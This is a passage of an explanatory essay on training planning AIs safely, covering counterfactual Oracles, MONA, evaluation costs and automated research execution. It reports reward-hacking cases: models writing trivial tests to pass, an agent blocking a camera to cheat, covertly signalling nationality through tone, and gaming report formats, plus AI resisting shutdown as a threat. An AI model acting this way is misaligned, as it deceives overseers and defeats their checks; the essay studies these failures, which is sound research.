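$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The Oracle maximises this by answering with the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the answer, written $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with profit forecasts for 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast would therefore earn 10.5 if the published forecast was 10.5 (4.2 plus 6.3). An Oracle AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to inflate them. The counterfactual Oracle was rewarded only for the accuracy of forecasts that nobody read, so it learned to forecast 6. When people did read that forecast,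 it was too low, because the company then earned 7.8.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this Oracle has no incentive to influence its readers: the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world where they read the answer. But a plan is supposed to influence the world. If nobody reads a plan, nobody carries it out, so the chance of reaching the goal $G$ during an erasure is the same for every plan $p$:

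$$P(G \mid E, p) = P(G \mid E)$$

The bakery's bill would be the same whatever the hidden page contained, so all plans would get the same expected reward and the AI would learn nothing about planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world the AI imagines while working out its answer. That avoids withholding real answers, but an unread plan still wouldn't affect the outcome in the imagined world.

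A machine could carry out plans that nobody has read. This might be acceptable for a small computer experiment, but it would give up the main safety advantage of an Oracle AI, which is that people decide what to do. It is more practical to ask the counterfactual Oracle to forecast the results of plans that come from elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment during erasures. Similarly, a chain of bakeries could ask how much night baking would save and try it in one shop during each erasure, so that the Oracle would be rewarded for forecasting the 5% saving accurately.

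### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, is better suited to choosing plans. It picks an answer from a fixed list that people have checked for anything dangerous. People act on its answer and reward it once they see the result. If the list contains ten energy-saving plans written by engineers, the Oracle can only name one of them, so it can't add a misleading argument. It also gains nothing from picking an appealing plan that fails.

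An Oracle that chooses from a list can't suggest a plan that nobody has thought of. A longer list gives it more freedom but is harder to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers when people trust only messages that pick from 32 options. Two Oracles could each supply half of the answer, but the combined answer might be dangerous even if each half is harmless. To prevent this, people must score and reward one Oracle's half before they ask the other Oracle. An AI that builds a plan by choosing steps from several lists raises the same concern, and waiting for results between steps could take years.

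### When an AI can manipulate the results

Waiting for results can create another problem when an AI acts or gives advice repeatedly. Suppose an AI advises a bakery every month and is rewarded for the saving shown in the annual energy report. In January, it recommends a new way of filling in the report. In June, it recommends a change that saves energy only according to that report. Each recommendation may look harmless, but together they earn the AI a reward for a saving that doesn't exist.

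Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* describes a training method for preventing reward hacks that take several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

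$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j, a_j)$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The AI gains nothing in January from a reward it might collect in June, so training doesn't teach it to prepare the false saving. It can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, if the overseer can see why they are useful.

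In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem properly. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the program's score no longer influenced how the model wrote the tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinary one but did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

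Appealing plans exploit the overseer's forecast. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and a written plan counts as one step however many years it covers. The MONA paper acknowledges that the AI still has an incentive to make a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If an evaluator expects night baking to halve the bill, MONA rewards the night-baking plan. For an Oracle AI that writes one complete plan at a time, MONA is equivalent to ordinary approval reward.

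Smaller steps would help, and *MONA* recommends making each one no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The bakery's owner could approve a month of measuring where the electricity goes, then use the readings to judge the next proposal. The readings would improve the forecast for the second step without changing the reward for the first.

Forecasts can be good enough when their errors are random. *MONA* reports that in a simple simulated world, an AI performed well without reward hacking even when approval was very noisy, provided that it could plan a suitable number of steps ahead. That test did not include errors that evaluators share, such as the mistaken belief that night baking saves electricity.

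An agent can also fail to learn the task when its overseer is a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the same simulated world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath replaced perfect approval with models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the pilot used 1,536 training steps and the original used about a million.

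### Foresight or hindsight?

*RLHS* recommends showing evaluators the consequences, while *MONA* warns that this can bring reward hacking back. In another *MONA* experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to grant the loan. *MONA* constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. When approval of a rewritten application depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

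Scoring in hindsight works well when an evaluator misjudges a single piece of advice but can check the outcome, as in the shopping task. Scoring in foresight is safer when an AI has many opportunities to influence how people measure the outcome. *MONA* says that current systems probably don't need its method and that developers should try better monitoring first.

A developer could reward a plan only if people approve it in advance and its results are good. This would give no reward to the night-baking plan, or to a plan that openly moves the refrigerators to the neighbour's meter. It would still reward manipulation that reviewers overlook, so a heavily trained AI might learn to hide its manipulation.

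### What it costs to wait

The researchers in the Stanford study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Scoring 10,000 plans in this way would take

$$10{,}000 \times 103 = 1{,}030{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

Carrying out 10,000 proposals would take more than 550 people working full-time for a year. Reading them would take about 5,300 hours, at the study's average of 32 minutes per review. Training can easily require 10,000 results. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each task, and each comparison involves two outcomes. Results also arrive late. By the time a bakery has a year of bills, the developer may have replaced the AI that wrote the plan.

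One way to save money is to carry out a random sample and use approval for the rest. Let $q$ be the share of plans that people carry out, and let $I$ be 1 for those plans and 0 for the others. The reward

$$R = J + \frac{I}{q}(T - J)$$

equals the true value $T$ on average, whatever the error in the judged value $J$. With $q$ at 1%, people would spend about 10,300 hours on 100 plans. But the individual rewards would vary enormously. The night-baking plan would earn 50 in 99 cases out of 100 and −4,450 in the other, which averages 5.

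Developers would probably do better to use the 100 results to train a model that corrects the evaluators' ratings. This works for common mistakes. If evaluators overrate a type of plan that makes up 5% of all plans, the sample will contain about five examples. But if the type makes up only 0.1%, the sample has a 90% chance of containing none, and training the AI could then make such plans common. Developers therefore have to keep sampling as the AI changes.

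Evaluators also have to choose at random which plans to carry out. If they carry out only the plans they like, they will never discover the good ones they underrate. Random selection also keeps the AI from doing honest work only on the plans that people will check. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, sees random selection as central to the counterfactual Oracle too.

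Interim milestones can reduce the hours needed further. Suppose ten hours of work are enough to rule out 90% of plans, and people spend the full 103 hours only on the rest. The total for 10,000 plans falls to 193,000 hours. This resembles running small trials before adoption, except that the results also train the AI. The milestone has to measure progress towards the goal. The night-baking plan would get full marks on "all baking moved to the night by March" but not on "electricity costs down by a fifth by March".

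Milestones can also reward plans whose harm comes later. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on this error. If the benefit in each period lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each period counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then an evaluator who stops watching after $N$ periods misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

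With monthly benefits between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, two policies can differ by at most 10 points in total. The error is at most 2.5 points after one year and 0.7 after two. These limits are small only because the formula gives so little weight to the distant future. A loss in the fifth year counts for less than 1% of the same loss today, so anyone who cares about it has to wait longer.

### Letting computers carry out the plans

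Software can test some AI research plans automatically. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The researchers tried it on training a small language model faster and on improving another small model's results in maths.

They first used the scores to guide a search. In each round, they gave a language model the results of earlier ideas, and it combined the successful ones or proposed something different. Within ten rounds, the best idea for the maths task had raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search clearly outperformed generating the same number of ideas without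 feedback and keeping the best.

Using the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning worked less well. The average idea improved, with accuracy on the maths task rising from 25% to 34%, but the best ideas did not. Ideas that failed to run received no reward, and ideas produced after longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to reason less and propose ones that reliably ran. On the speed task, versions of the same two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 by the end.

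This is almost the opposite of rewarding appealing but infeasible plans. The reward penalised infeasibility so heavily that the model stopped proposing risky ideas, even though one excellent idea would have been worth more than many mediocre ones. Rewards based on results may uncover strategies that raters would miss, as Silver and Sutton hoped, but this evidently depends on how the training treats failure and variety.

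Automation greatly reduces the human labour. At the Stanford rate, people would have needed nearly 900,000 hours to carry out the speed task's roughly 8,700 ideas. Automated execution used at most about 29,000 hours of graphics-processor time. But these ideas were changes to existing programs and could be scored within minutes, while the Stanford projects included designing the experiments and writing a paper.

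Automatic scores don't remove the need for judgement. During early development, AI-written changes repeatedly let the model being trained see the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation. They also did not test whether the winning ideas would work on larger models. *AutoResearch* (2026), a later system, separates generating an idea from carrying it out. The second stage includes the question of why anyone should accept the experiment's conclusion, which a person or another AI still has to answer.

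### Plans that cannot wait for results

Delayed scoring improves later plans by letting earlier ones fail. This is reasonable when failures do little harm and similar plans come up often, as with ideas for prompting a model or saving energy in a chain of bakeries. It's a poor way to learn about plans that could cause irreversible harm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 attempts is 63%.

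People can still learn from some irreversible failures. A patient can't undo a failed operation, but surgeons can change what they do for the next patient, which is one reason medicine relies on small trials and informed consent. Other failures could prevent any later correction, such as releasing a self-spreading organism into the wild or deploying an AI that can copy itself and resist being shut down. According to *MONA*, developers today can probably detect and fix most reward hacking before it causes a catastrophe, but they may not be able to once models can replicate themselves.

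Evaluators of plans that could fail this badly have to rely on forecasts and safer substitutes, as Bowkis and colleagues point out for alignment. They can sometimes reduce the risk by putting the reversible steps first, so that the results arrive before the irreversible one. For example, a bakery can try baking at night for a month before it gives up the lease on its daytime kitchen. But this doesn't work when the first real test of a plan is also the irreversible step.
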